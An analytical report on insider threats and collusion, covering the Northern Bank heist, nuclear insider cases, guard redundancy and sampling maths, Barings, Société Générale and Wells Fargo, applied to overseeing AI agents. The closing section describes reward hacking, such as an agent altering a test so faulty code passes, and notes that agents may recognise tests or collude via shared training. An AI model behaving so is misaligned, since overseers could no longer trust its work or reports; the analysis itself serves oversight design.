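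Honest insiders can be forced to act together. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, whose vault would open only if two managers cooperated. The thieves took both managers' families hostage. (Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, and a court acquitted him.) Even perfect screening of the managers would not have prevented the theft, because the thieves created the correlation by applying the same pressure to both. Coerced employees were the most common form of inside help in the heists Sandia studied.

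Camp and Williams, in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, analysed seven publicly documented cases at nuclear and radiological sites. Only one, at the Elektrokhimpribor plant in Russia, was a known conspiracy of insiders. It included the director of isotope production, the deputy head of finance, engineers, chemists and technicians, so several of the people who should have checked one another were taking part. Other workers knew about it and excused it on the grounds that there was no other way to earn money. One case in seven is compatible with conspiracies making up anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60% of insider cases. None of the seven sites had a strong habit of reporting colleagues.

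Bunn and Sagan draw ten lessons from their cases, most of them warnings against relying on any one layer of defence. Background checks cover a person's past, and some people turn against their employer within months of passing one. Insiders also learn how the defences work. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Russia, for example, searched the bureau's database to see whether it was investigating him. Staff break security rules that slow down their work, and some do serious damage without meaning to. Managers tend to believe that insider threats are a problem for other organisations, and may not plan for what happens if prevention fails.

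### Luch, the 1998 plot and Doel 4

Three nuclear cases show how little is publicly known about the number of people involved. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a trusted, long-serving employee, stole 1.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90% from the Luch Production Association in Podolsk, near Moscow. He acted alone and, according to Camp and Williams, wanted to buy a new stove and refrigerator. Designers of defences had this kind of insider in mind, and screening for political loyalty would probably not have identified him.

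In 1998 Russia's security service announced that it had foiled a conspiracy by insiders at one of the country's largest nuclear weapons facilities. According to Bunn and Sagan, the conspirators aimed to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb and about twelve times what Smirnov took. The security service was claiming credit for itself, but an official of the atomic energy ministry later discussed the attempt too.

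In August 2014 someone sabotaged the turbine of the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium, causing about $200 million of damage but no release of radiation. Investigators concluded that an insider was responsible, but Camp and Williams reported in 2020 that the perpetrator was still unidentified. It is therefore unclear whether the culprit had help or whether screening had missed warning signs. A different worker with access to Doel's vital areas, Ilyass Boughalab, passed a security review in 2009 and left in late 2012, well before the sabotage, to fight for terrorists in Syria. His case shows that a sound clearance can go out of date within four years.

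### When more guards make a site less secure

After the September 2001 attacks, American nuclear sites hired more guards. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that this could increase the risk because an extra guard may be a traitor, guards may leave the work to one another, and people who feel better protected may take more risks.

Indira Gandhi's assassination shows how adding a guard can increase the danger. Sagan described it in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded discussion at Stanford. After death threats against the Indian prime minister in 1984, her security staff reorganised her guards to stop an attack from outside and added more, including a cousin of Beant Singh, her favourite bodyguard. This gave Singh an accomplice, and the two men arranged to work the same shift and shot her.

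A simple calculation shows when the danger outweighs the benefit. Suppose that each honest guard independently has a chance e of stopping an attack, that each guard independently has a chance p of being a traitor, and that a single traitor is enough to let the attackers in. The chance that n guards protect the site is

(1 − p)^n × [1 − (1 − e)^n].

The first factor falls as the force grows, while the second rises towards 1. Going from n guards to n + 1 helps only if

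p < e(1 − e)^n / [1 − (1 − e)^(n+1)].

If e is 75%, a second guard is worth having if p is below 20%. A third is worth having only if p is below 4.8%, a fourth below 1.2% and a fifth below 0.3%. With p at 1%, four guards are best, and the site is safe 95.7% of the time. Ten guards would lower that to 90.4%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that one traitor is enough to defeat the defence. Bunn replied to Sagan that one traitor among five guards facing three attackers would be a serious problem, but one among twenty would make little difference. A larger force also has enough people to apply a two-person rule. Whether another member helps therefore depends on what powers that person has. A new guard with keys to the vault is another possible thief, whereas a new inspector who can raise an alarm but cannot open anything adds a chance of detection and, if dishonest, will mostly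 fail to report.

Sagan's second reason, that people leave work to one another, applies even if everyone is honest. Before Nidal Hasan, an American army officer, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, two offices of a counterterrorism task force knew that he was writing to a prominent extremist. Each thought the other was monitoring his messages, but neither was. One office with sole responsibility might have monitored them.

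Sagan illustrated the effect with a guard who is 75% effective alone and loses 15 percentage points for every colleague added. Bunn showed how much depends on the form of that assumption. The table applies the formula 1 − (1 − e)^n, where e now changes with the size of the force, to Sagan's version and two of Bunn's alternatives:

| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added colleague | Each keeps 85% of effectiveness per added colleague | Each keeps 95% |
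|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | over 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% |

In Sagan's version, the force is useless once it reaches six guards. Bunn considered this implausible because many sites employ far more, but he had no public data to show which curve was right. He suggested collecting some from exercises in which mock attackers test a site's defences. The results of such exercises can be misleading. At the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, the guard contractor received top scores and $2.2 million in bonuses until 2003. Government inspectors then found that its managers had been telling guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target.

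An organisation can also add guards faster than it can vet them. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security service that hires whenever the public feels unsafe. The capacity to supervise guards stays fixed, so each new recruit makes infiltration more likely. Security improves at first, then falls before reaching its target, which prompts more hiring until the money runs out. The simulation shows that p may rise with N if screening doesn't expand along with the workforce. It can't show how common such a spiral is, because it used no real data and had Sagan's mechanisms built in from the start. Copying an AI model avoids hasty recruitment, since every copy has the same training, but somebody still has to decide what permissions each instance gets.

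### Checking a random sample

Inspectors can look for wrongdoing without relying on anyone inside the site to report it. International inspectors who verify a country's nuclear material may face thousands of containers, far too many to measure each one, so they measure a random sample. The sample size they need depends on how many containers someone has falsified.

Let there be N containers, d of them falsified, and suppose the inspectors choose n at random. They miss all the falsified ones only if every one of the d is among the N − n containers they leave alone. The chance of this for the first falsified container is (N − n)/N, or 1 − n/N. If the first has escaped, the chance for the second is (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), which is slightly smaller, and so on. The chance of missing all d is therefore at most about

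(1 − n/N)^d.

Let β be the chance of missing them all that the inspectors are willing to accept. Setting the expression equal to β and solving for n gives

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d)).

With 10,000 containers and a β of 5%, the required samples are:

| Falsified containers (d) | Share of the total | Containers to inspect (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 2,590 |
| 100 | 1% | about 295 |
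| 300 | 3% | about 99 |
| 1,000 | 10% | about 30 |

Random inspection thus takes less work as the bad fraction rises, whereas voting takes more. For all but the smallest d, the required sample is roughly 3 divided by the bad fraction and hardly depends on the total number of containers. If 1% of 100,000 containers were false, inspectors would need to check about 299, only four more than for 10,000 containers.

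Nuclear inspectors can estimate d, the number of containers a thief would have to falsify, because they know roughly how much material a bomb requires and how much each container holds. An organisation checking the work of AI agents could estimate d the same way for harms that take many bad actions, such as a long series of small thefts. For a harm that takes one action, d is 1, and sampling takes almost as much work as checking everything.

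A successful inspection also shows only that something is wrong. With 300 false containers and a sample of 99, inspectors would find about three on average and miss the other 297. To find those, they would have to check the remaining containers or find a common cause that identified the false ones.

The formula assumes that an inspector who opens a false container will recognise it. If the inspector recognises it only with probability q, independently each time, the required sample is n/q. For 100 false containers, this is about 590 inspections if q is 50% and 2,950 if q is 10%. If there is only one false container and q is 50%, an inspector who opens every container will still miss it half the time.

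Errors that all the inspections share are worse, because a larger sample does not reduce them. If there is a 10% chance that the inspectors' method cannot detect the kind of falsification in use, the chance of missing it is at least 10% even if they open all 10,000 containers. Bunn and Sagan cite evidence that this kind of failure can happen in practice. In a test of 120 types of tamper-evident seal, including sophisticated fibre-optic ones, the testers defeated every type without leaving signs that the usual inspection would catch.

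Inspectors must also choose the sample in a way that staff cannot predict. At a Russian institute that Bunn visited in the mid-2000s, staff switched off the more sensitive of two radiation monitors every Thursday because emissions from the building next door triggered it, and everyone who worked there knew the schedule. A sealed container at least doesn't change when an inspector picks it, whereas the guards at Y-12 performed better because they knew a test was coming. For AI agents, this favours sampling finished work over watching them in tests they might recognise.

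## Barings and Société Générale: one trader and the separation of duties

Banks let individual employees commit very large sums, and their main protection is *separation of duties*, which means that the person who carries out a task is not the person who records or checks it. The trader Nick Leeson ruined Barings, a London merchant bank, in 1995, working from an office where the bank had never separated these duties. The French bank Société Générale had separated them, but its trader Jérôme Kerviel still cost it €4.9 billion in 2008. Its staff queried his trades dozens of times before anyone discovered the fraud.

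### How a bank divides a trade

Suppose a trader buys a thousand futures on a share index. A future is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price set now. The trader works in the *front office*, where a desk manager should review the traders' positions and profits. The *middle office* helps record the trade and makes the first checks on its size and results. The *back office* confirms the trade with the other party and handles payment and delivery. Risk-control staff, who don't answer to the trading managers, compare the bank's positions with its limits. Accountants reconcile the traders' figures with the bank's books, and internal auditors examine whether all these checks exist and work.

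Each group should catch something different. The desk manager should notice profits that a trader's assigned work can't explain, and risk control should notice a bet that is too large. The back office should notice a fake trade when the supposed counterparty won't confirm it. A trader who wants to hide a loss therefore needs an accomplice in the back office or a false record that the back office never checks.

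Giving one person both jobs has the same effect as a correlation (ρ) of 1 between trader and clerk. If each person has a 3% chance of being dishonest (p = 3%), combining the jobs raises the chance that no honest person holds either one from 0.09% to 3%.

### Dual control and compulsory leave

*Dual control*, the banking form of the two-person rule, requires two employees to each supply a key, code or signature before a vault opens or a payment goes out. It works better against dishonesty than against force. Robbers got around it at the Northern Bank by taking both managers' families hostage.

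With a third keyholder, the robbers would have had to take one more family hostage, so their work grows only in proportion to the number of keyholders. But if managers turn dishonest independently, each with a 3% probability, every extra keyholder makes a successful theft about 33 times less likely. A time lock that nobody on the premises can override would protect against both coercion and dishonesty, because the staff would be unable to open it, just as submarine crews can't open a safe whose combination they don't know.

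Compulsory leave makes an employee stay away for several days in a row while a colleague does the job. It targets frauds that need constant upkeep, such as a false entry that someone must replace before it falls due. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers. The median loss was $65,000 where the employer had job rotation or compulsory leave and $128,000 where it had neither, and the median fraud lasted eight months instead of twelve. But larger organisations were four times as likely as small ones to have this control, and were also more likely to have every other control, so leave may account for only part of the difference.

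The nearest equivalent for an AI agent would be to hand its half-finished task to a new instance that sees the files but not the first instance's explanation of them. If the new instance is a copy of the same model, it may continue what the first one was doing.

### Barings: one man in both jobs

The main account of the collapse is the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), which resulted from a Bank of England inquiry. Hansard (1995), the record of Parliament, contains the Chancellor's summary of the report's findings. Leeson joined Barings Futures Singapore in 1992 as general manager and head trader, and he also ran the back office that processed his trades.

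Barings had authorised Nick Leeson to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying on one and selling on the other. This carries little risk, because the two positions offset each other. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) explains that he instead made unauthorised bets on the direction of Japanese shares and bonds. He put the losses in secret accounts and altered the number and details of the trades that staff in London saw. The hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. When the bank collapsed on 26 February 1995, they were £827 million, more than twice its capital.

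Barings' internal auditors noticed the double role in August 1994 and recommended ending it. According to *2020 hindsight* (2020), an article on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, the Singapore office's managers said that it had ended, but it had not, and nobody checked. About three-quarters of the final loss came after the end of 1994, and the Reserve Bank of Australia thought that Barings might have survived if the loss had been discovered that December.

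People outside Singapore also had reasons for suspicion. The London office sent money to Leeson's office without any independent check on his requests. London managers generally believed they were lending it to clients, yet these loans exceeded £300 million and the clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral. Leeson's supposedly low-risk trading at one point appeared to generate over 60% of the revenue of Barings' derivatives business worldwide.

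On 11 January 1995 the Singapore exchange complained in a letter that, because Leeson was away, Barings could not explain a $100 million shortfall in account 88888, where he kept the losses. The Independent reported the letter later that year. Leeson's absence had exposed a problem, as compulsory leave should, but the bank left him in charge and failed less than seven weeks later. The Independent also reported that floor traders in the Singapore office knew that much of the apparently profitable business was fictitious.

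The inquiry could not establish whether Leeson acted alone. Legal obstacles prevented it from seeing some of the Singapore documents, and Leeson declined to take part. His solicitors said the inquiry's conclusions were inaccurate in various respects but gave no details.

### Société Générale: 74 alerts

Kerviel's desk had a market-risk limit of €125 million. Between 2 and 18 January 2008 he built up a €49 billion bet that European share indices would rise, nearly 400 times the limit. The bank closed the position over three days and lost €6.4 billion. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the report by the bank's own inspectors, puts the overall loss at €4.9 billion, after subtracting the €1.5 billion that Kerviel's hidden bets made in 2007. His hidden index positions were at zero on 31 December, so if the bank had caught him that day, it would have made a large profit from his bets.

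The limit applied to the desk's net position, so Kerviel hid each real bet by entering a fictitious one in the opposite direction. The inspectors found 947 such entries and another 115 that created false profits or losses, mostly by pairing an invented purchase with an invented sale at a different price. In March 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in a solar company at €63 and selling them at €53, which produced a fictitious loss of €22.7 million to hide a real gain. He often gave the false trades a distant start date because the bank did not seek confirmation until a few days before that date, and he cancelled the trades before then.

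Kerviel was weakly supervised. His desk manager left in January 2007 and the bank had no replacement until April. In March Kerviel approved the earnings of his own main portfolio, which put him in much the same position as Leeson that month. The new manager did not examine individual trades. Kerviel's declared earnings rose from €7 million in 2006 to €43 million in 2007, and €25 million of the 2007 figure supposedly came from an activity that the inspectors estimated had earned him about €3 million. A more senior manager spoke to him four times about his reluctance to take holidays, but accepted his explanation that his father had died.

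The inspectors counted 74 alerts between June 2006 and January 2008, of which 39 were directly linked to the fraud, 25 were indirectly linked and 10 had no established link. Market-risk staff raised 25 of the 74. Another 13 came from a monthly comparison of the traders' figures with the accounts, and 10 came from a search for trades that the front-office and back-office systems recorded differently.

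The inspectors found only three cases in which staff broke the rules in handling these alerts. But the rules required staff to clear a discrepancy, and did not explicitly require them to verify the trader's explanation or tell a superior. When someone questioned a trade, Kerviel could cancel it, and the discrepancy disappeared. Market-risk staff put the anomalies down to recurring faults in the recording of trades. In June 2007 accountants found discrepancies of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the bank and a subsidiary, and accepted the explanation that someone had entered the wrong counterparty. The middle office did tell senior trading managers twice that Kerviel's explanations did not make sense, but the managers did nothing.

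Kerviel also varied his methods so that he seldom had to deal with the same person twice. This resembles a Byzantine fault, but unlike the loyal lieutenants in the Byzantine generals problem, the bank's control staff had no routine for comparing what he had told each of them.

If each of the 39 directly linked alerts independently had a 10% chance of exposing Kerviel, the chance of the first 38 all failing would have been only about 1 in 55. One success in 39 suggests a chance closer to 2.6% for each alert. More plausibly, the alerts were not independent, because in nearly every case the staff asked Kerviel for an explanation and accepted it.

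The last investigation began in a similar way. On 7 January 2008 a daily risk report showed an enormous exposure to one counterparty, which came from eight fictitious trades. An employee asked Kerviel about them and later admitted that she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the trades, the exposure vanished from the report, and the risk staff closed the matter. But the accountants calculating the bank's capital requirement were using data from before the cancellation. They found the trades on 15 January and kept asking about them. Kerviel then named a different counterparty and forged an email to support his story. On 19 January the bank contacted that counterparty and learned that the trades were fictitious.

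The inspectors were investigating their own employer, which had an interest in showing that only one trader knew. Mediapart reported that Kerviel insisted from the start that his superiors knew what he was doing, and that they denied it. The inspectors found no evidence that the superiors knew. They found what they called indications of collusion by a middle-office assistant, but they could not question him and left the matter to the courts. The fraud may not have required an accomplice. When colleagues asked the assistant about a discrepancy in July 2007, he passed on Kerviel's explanation unchanged, and an honest assistant who trusted Kerviel might have done the same.

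### A missing check and an unheeded one

A missing check is easier to find than one that exists but doesn't work. Barings' auditors could see that Leeson ran the back office even if they didn't know he had lost money. At Société Générale the divisions existed and their staff mostly followed the procedures, so an auditor who confirmed this could have concluded that the bank was safe. To discover that nobody pursued alerts, the auditor would have had to trace what happened to some past alerts, or plant a false trade and see what happened.

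Neither bank's failure was purely a matter of separating duties. Barings ignored its auditors and the Singapore exchange. Société Générale acknowledged that it had no checks on cancelled trades, on trades with deferred start dates or on unusually large positions before netting. Any of these checks would probably have exposed Kerviel, but one more report of a suspicious trade would have achieved little if the recipient had again asked only Kerviel about it.

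Missing checks may be a more common failing than ignored alerts. Fraud examiners in the ACFE survey named a lack of controls as the main weakness in 33% of cases and the override of existing controls in 19%. The 19% figure is only a rough guide to how often people ignore alerts, because overriding a control usually means deliberately going around it.

### How often fraudsters work together

Separation of duties assumes that the person who checks a fraud is unlikely to be part of it. In the ACFE survey, however, almost half the frauds had more than one perpetrator:

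| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Other employees made up 48% of the answers about who else took part, while suppliers made up 29% and customers 11%, so the share of frauds in which employees colluded with one another is probably well below 49%. The losses don't show that adding an accomplice makes a given fraud larger, since someone planning a large fraud may need more help.

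The way the association chose its cases probably exaggerates collusion. It asked each examiner to describe the single largest fraud he or she had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Since frauds with several perpetrators tend to be larger, examiners would report them disproportionately often. Suppose each examiner had investigated five frauds and that those with several perpetrators were always larger than the rest. The reported case would then have several perpetrators whenever at least one of the five did. If c is the true share of such frauds, the survey would show

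1 − (1 − c)^5,

which equals 49% when c is only about 13%. That is close to the 10% in the RAND database of insider crimes. The assumption is extreme, because some lone fraudsters steal more than some groups, so under this model the true share would lie somewhere between 13% and 49%.

The survey also leaves out frauds that nobody detected, and those in which the examiner was not reasonably sure who was responsible. Groups may be better than individuals at hiding a fraud, or more likely to include someone who talks, so it is unclear which way these omissions bias the results. Because the survey counts frauds and not employees, it can't provide a value for p.

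### How much depends on p

The figure of 0.09% for a dishonest trader and a dishonest clerk assumes that an honest clerk always stops the fraud. Let m be the chance that an honest checker misses it or fails to act, and let r be the chance that the checker is dishonest if the trader is, which is p + ρ(1 − p). The fraud gets through if the trader is dishonest and the checker is either dishonest or honest but ineffective:

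P(fraud gets through) = p × [r + (1 − r)m].

| Honest checker fails (m) | p = 3%, ρ = 0 | p = 3%, ρ = 0.1 | p = 0.3%, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.09% | 0.38% | 0.0009% |
| 5% | 0.24% | 0.51% | 0.016% |
| 50% | 1.55% | 1.69% | 0.15% |
| 90% | 2.71% | 2.74% | 0.27% |

Once m is much larger than p, honest checkers' failures let through far more fraud than dishonest checkers do. Correlation in dishonesty then hardly matters, and cutting p by a factor of ten cuts the risk by a factor of about ten instead of a hundred. Société Générale seems to have been near the bottom of the table. A bank in that position gains more from making its honest staff better at catching fraud than from looking for accomplices.

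Screening alone could not have made the bank safe. Kerviel's division had 143 traders, and one of them was enough. For a 95% chance that none of the 143 is a rogue, p must be below about one in 2,800. Background checks are unlikely to achieve that, because most fraudsters have nothing to find. Among the perpetrators in the ACFE survey whose employers had checked them before hiring, 88% had come through without a warning sign. (The survey can't show how many would-be fraudsters the checks kept out.)

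Acting on alerts helps more. If each alert has an independent 2.6% chance of exposing a fraud, the fraud survives 38 alerts 37% of the time. If the chance is 10%, it survives 1.8% of the time. Achieving the same improvement by lowering p would require a p about 20 times smaller. The gain would be smaller if the same trader could explain away every alert, so the most useful rule is probably to require investigators to get confirmation from someone the trader does not control.

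This depends on p staying low enough for staff to investigate properly. About 25 people took part in the five days of questions that finally exposed Kerviel. If 10% of the 143 traders had been doing the same thing, the bank would have had 14 such frauds and, at 74 alerts each, more than a thousand alerts to pursue. At Wells Fargo, an American bank, thousands of employees broke the rules.

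## Wells Fargo: misconduct by thousands of employees under the same incentives

Barings and Société Générale each suffered huge losses because of one trader. At Wells Fargo, thousands of employees in branches across the United States opened accounts without customers' consent. They did not need to coordinate, because they all had the same kind of sales target.

The most detailed account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). Four independent directors of the bank oversaw the investigation, and a law firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, declined to take part. The directors had a motive to spare the board, and Bloxham (2017), in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, accused them of largely ignoring the board's central role. The bank's later admissions to prosecutors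 provide a useful check on the report. In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of February 2020, the bank agreed to pay $3 billion and accepted a statement of facts that it promised not to contradict publicly.

### Sales targets and unauthorised accounts

The Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, measured success by the number of products it sold, such as savings accounts and debit cards. Its leaders raised the sales plan nearly every year until 2013. Staff called the plans "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Each region passed its target down to its branches, and daily reports ranked managers by sales. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a bonus of $250 for the quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Employees under investigation blamed pressure from their managers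 and seldom mentioned bonuses. Many employees feared losing their jobs if they missed their targets.

An employee short of the target could open an account in an existing customer's name and forge the signature. A new account often had to contain money before it counted as a sale, so some employees moved money into it from the customer's other accounts or deposited their own. Consultants identified 1,534,280 accounts that fitted this pattern, opened between May 2011 and July 2015. Some may have been genuine, but the bank later admitted to millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and products between 2002 and 2016. The false accounts also raised the base from which the bank calculated the next year's growth, which made honest selling harder.

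### How many employees took part

Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales misconduct between 1 January 2011 and 7 March 2016, or roughly 1,000 a year. The yearly counts were 935 in 2011 and 1,142 in 2012 (both including resignations), about 1,000 in 2013, 1,327 in 2014 and 960 in 2015. Executives said the annual figure was 1% of the Community Bank's workforce, which implies about 100,000 employees.

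Dividing the 5,300 dismissed employees by a staff of 100,000 gives 5.3%, but this overstates the share dismissed, because 30% to 41% of the staff left each year. If 35% left each year, about 280,000 people worked there at some point during the period, and the bank dismissed 1.9% of them. It referred more than 23,000 for investigation, or about 8%. Nobody knows what share broke the rules, because some of those referred may have been innocent, some offenders resigned first, and others escaped notice.

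The dismissal rate alone is not enough to determine p, the untrustworthy fraction of the workforce. If the bank catches a share d of its offenders each year, it dismisses d × p of its workforce. A rate of 1% a year could mean that p was 2% and the bank caught half the offenders, or that p was 10% and it caught a tenth of them. John Stumpf, the chief executive, took the 1% to mean that the other 99% were doing their jobs properly, which would follow only if the bank caught every offender.

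### Why the controls missed the cause

Unlike Société Générale, Wells Fargo acted on the warnings it received, but it treated thousands of allegations as separate failings by individual employees. CEO John Stumpf wrote "This is not systemic" to a colleague in 2015, after Los Angeles sued the bank.

In August 2004, the bank's own investigators concluded that employees were cheating because they feared for their jobs. They projected 680 cases of sales manipulation that year, up from 63 in 2000, and recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing sales goals. Their report reached the chief auditor and a senior employment lawyer, among others. But a task force left the report's content out of its memorandum to Tolstedt, and the bank did not abolish the goals for another twelve years.

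Supervisors were a poor check because they answered for the same targets. Sales made up a third of the bonus requirements for district managers and generally 20% to 25% for more senior managers. The law firm read 1,341 records of investigations that had ended in dismissal or resignation. Junior staff frequently accused branch managers of directing misconduct, but only nine records included an accusation that a district manager had explicitly ordered it. Explicit orders were often unnecessary. One employee said everyone knew what a manager meant when they said late in the day that the branch still needed a certain number of accounts.

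Several departments each had part of the evidence. Human resources held records of dismissals, turnover and complaints but had no way to combine them. Some employment lawyers recognised from about 2011 that sales pressure was a root cause of the misconduct, but their department concentrated on the cost of lawsuits, which was small. Auditors generally found that the procedures for catching offenders worked, but did not ask why there were so many offenders. The division's own risk and personnel officers reported to Tolstedt. When a regional head told the bank's chief risk officer in 2012 that the sales goals were unrealistic, Tolstedt told the regional head to stop talking to him. In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked how many people the whole division had dismissed, and received a presentation that mentioned only 230.

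Wells Fargo's directors concluded that the division's leaders had been unwilling to see that the sales model caused the misconduct. The bank went further in its admissions to the Department of Justice, saying that the leaders knew sales goals and pressure were the cause and led others to blame individual employees. If so, better analysis inside the division would not have helped much. The bank needed a way for the evidence to reach the board without passing through Tolstedt's staff.

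Customers had no sales targets, so they could have exposed the false accounts. Some employees therefore replaced customers' phone numbers and email addresses with false ones, in some cases so that the bank could not reach them for satisfaction surveys. Millions of accounts had a Wells Fargo email address, a generic phone number, or the address of a branch or an employee's home. The bank has since begun to email customers automatically when someone opens an account in their name, which is a good check only if employees can't change the email address.

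### When a whole branch takes part

Misconduct could be far more common at individual branches than the 1% rate across the division. In 2002 investigators found that almost everyone at one Colorado branch had taken part in manipulating a sales promotion, and tellers said that managers had told them to do it or had supported it. Rules also become harder to enforce as more people break them. The bank's insurance against employee dishonesty normally required it to dismiss known offenders. Several left, but dismissing the rest would have removed most of the branch's tellers and bankers, so the bank obtained an exception from its insurer. In late 2013 the division paused its active monitoring for sales misconduct after executives became worried about the number of dismissals.

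Suppose a company has 1,000 branches of ten people each, and its 100 offenders all work in 20 of those branches, five in each. The overall fraction of offenders, p, is 1%. Two people drawn at random from the whole company are both offenders about 0.01% of the time, but two people drawn from the same randomly chosen branch are both offenders about 0.44% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.44.

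An auditor who examined 300 of the 10,000 employees at random would find about three offenders. If the auditor found exactly three, there would be an 88% chance that they came from three different branches, so they would probably look like isolated cases. The auditor would discover the clusters only by also examining the offenders' colleagues.

Figures for whole states can hide such clusters too. California produced 28% of Wells Fargo's sales-misconduct allegations between 2007 and 2016, but much of that reflected its large workforce. Its rate per employee was among the five highest of any state but did not stand out from the other four.

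### Misconduct records among financial advisers

Wells Fargo is a single company, and it is well known because so many of its employees misbehaved. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) covers a whole profession, using the public records of about 1.2 million people registered as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. The researchers counted six of the 23 kinds of disclosure in these records as misconduct, including customer disputes that ended in a settlement or award. By this measure, 7.28% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and 0.60% received a new misconduct disclosure in any one year.

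Of the advisers with a record, 27% had more than one disclosure, while the researchers calculated that chance alone would produce about 2%. They contrasted this with medical malpractice, which has a similar annual rate of roughly 1% but affects more than half of American doctors at some point. The same annual rate can therefore come from a small group of repeat offenders or from occasional lapses by most of the profession.

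The share of advisers with a misconduct record also varied by firm. Among firms with at least 100 advisers, the average was 8% and the median was 5%. The share was nearly one in five at Oppenheimer & Co. and one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Hiring helps explain the gap. 48% of offenders left their firm in the year after their misconduct, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of the offenders who left found another job in the industry within a year, and they tended to join firms that already employed more offenders.

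Even a gap this wide implies only a small correlation, because most advisers at the worse firm still have clean records. If Oppenheimer and USAA were the same size and made up the whole profession, p would be 10.9% and ρ about 0.07. With p at 7.28%, a ρ of 0.07 would raise the share of pairs in which both advisers had misconduct records from 0.53% to 1.0%. The correlation within branches could be higher.

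These records omit unreported offences, and they may include complaints that a firm settled even though the adviser had done nothing wrong. Advisers also take their records with them when they move, so the figure for Oppenheimer is not the share who misbehaved there. Misconduct was more common at firms with retail customers, so some of the difference between firms may come from the customers they serve.

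### Mergers as a test of contagion

Dishonest colleagues may have chosen the same employer, responded to the same incentives or learned from one another. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, used mergers to isolate the influence of colleagues on financial advisers. Suppose a firm with honest branches in Atlanta and Boston merges with another firm whose Atlanta advisers have a history of misconduct and whose Boston advisers do not. The first firm's advisers in both cities get new colleagues and the same new employer, but only those in Atlanta join offenders. If the conduct of those Atlanta advisers then worsens compared with that of their Boston counterparts, the cause is probably not the firm's incentives or the advisers' own choice of colleagues.

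Dimmock, Gerken and Graham found that financial advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it. In a 2015 draft, they describe data on 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011, for which they measured conduct over the three years before and after each merger. The effect persisted when they compared branches of the same firm in the same county, which makes local conditions a less likely cause. It was stronger between advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity.

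A 37% increase is small in absolute terms, raising the annual rate that Egan and colleagues found from 0.60% to about 0.82%. An article by Dimmock and Gerken, available on bobmorris.biz as *Research*, reports a much larger effect, with each case of misconduct leading to another 0.59 cases. Their multiplier of 1.59 equals 1/(1 − 0.37), which suggests that they treated a 37% rise in a small probability as 0.37 of an extra case, leading to 0.37² more, and so on. But among 20 colleagues with an annual rate of 0.60%, a 37% rise produces only about 0.04 extra cases a year.

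Contagion of this size could not by itself have corrupted almost a whole branch in Colorado. It may be stronger where managers teach the misconduct. Tolstedt praised the head of the Arizona region as a model and had other regional leaders study that leader's methods, which included intense sales pressure. One East Coast branch manager reported learning an improper way of bundling products while working on the West Coast. The merger study may also understate contagion, because it counts only substantiated complaints, and colleagues can teach one another how to avoid detection.

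### Removing offenders or removing the cause

A simple model shows why dismissals may achieve little when the cause remains. Suppose that each year pressure turns a share h of honest employees into offenders. The bank catches a share d of the offenders, another share t leave for ordinary reasons, and honest recruits replace everyone who goes. The number of offenders is stable when as many people start offending as leave, so that h(1 − p) = (d + t)p, which gives

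p = h / (h + d + t).

If h is 5%, d is 10% and t is 35%, then p is 10% and the bank dismisses 1% of its workforce a year, as Wells Fargo did. Doubling the share of offenders caught lowers p only to 8.3%, while halving h lowers it to 5.3%. Better vetting of recruits would not change p, because every recruit in the model starts out honest.

Wells Fargo's own figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. Dismissals and resignations for sales misconduct rose from 61 in the second quarter of 2007 to 447 in the last quarter of 2013, then fell to 162 in the first quarter of 2016, after the bank eased its sales goals. The share of new accounts that customers put money into fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose above 95% by 2016. However, the bank also improved its training and monitoring in those years, so the lower goals may explain only part of the improvement.

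### Employees and copies of a model

Developers train AI models partly by rewarding outputs that score well, and a model may learn to raise the score without doing the work. An AI agent that alters a test so that its faulty program passes is acting much like a banker who puts money into a fake account. A reviewer trained on the same reward may be no better a check on the agent than a branch manager with the same sales target. Replacing the agent also brings back the same model, whereas a bank that replaces a banker may hire someone honest.

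Employees also reacted differently to the same pressure. The bank never investigated most of them, and several regional leaders argued for lower goals. Copies of one model differ only in their contexts and the randomness of their output, so ρ could be much higher among them than among bankers, although only tests of the models can show how high it is.

Wells Fargo could remove the pressure on its staff by abolishing its sales goals. A model's disposition can outlast the training that produced it, so the developer may have to retrain the model instead of only changing an agent's instructions. But a successful retraining would correct every copy that uses the new version, whereas Wells Fargo had to change the habits of about 100,000 people.

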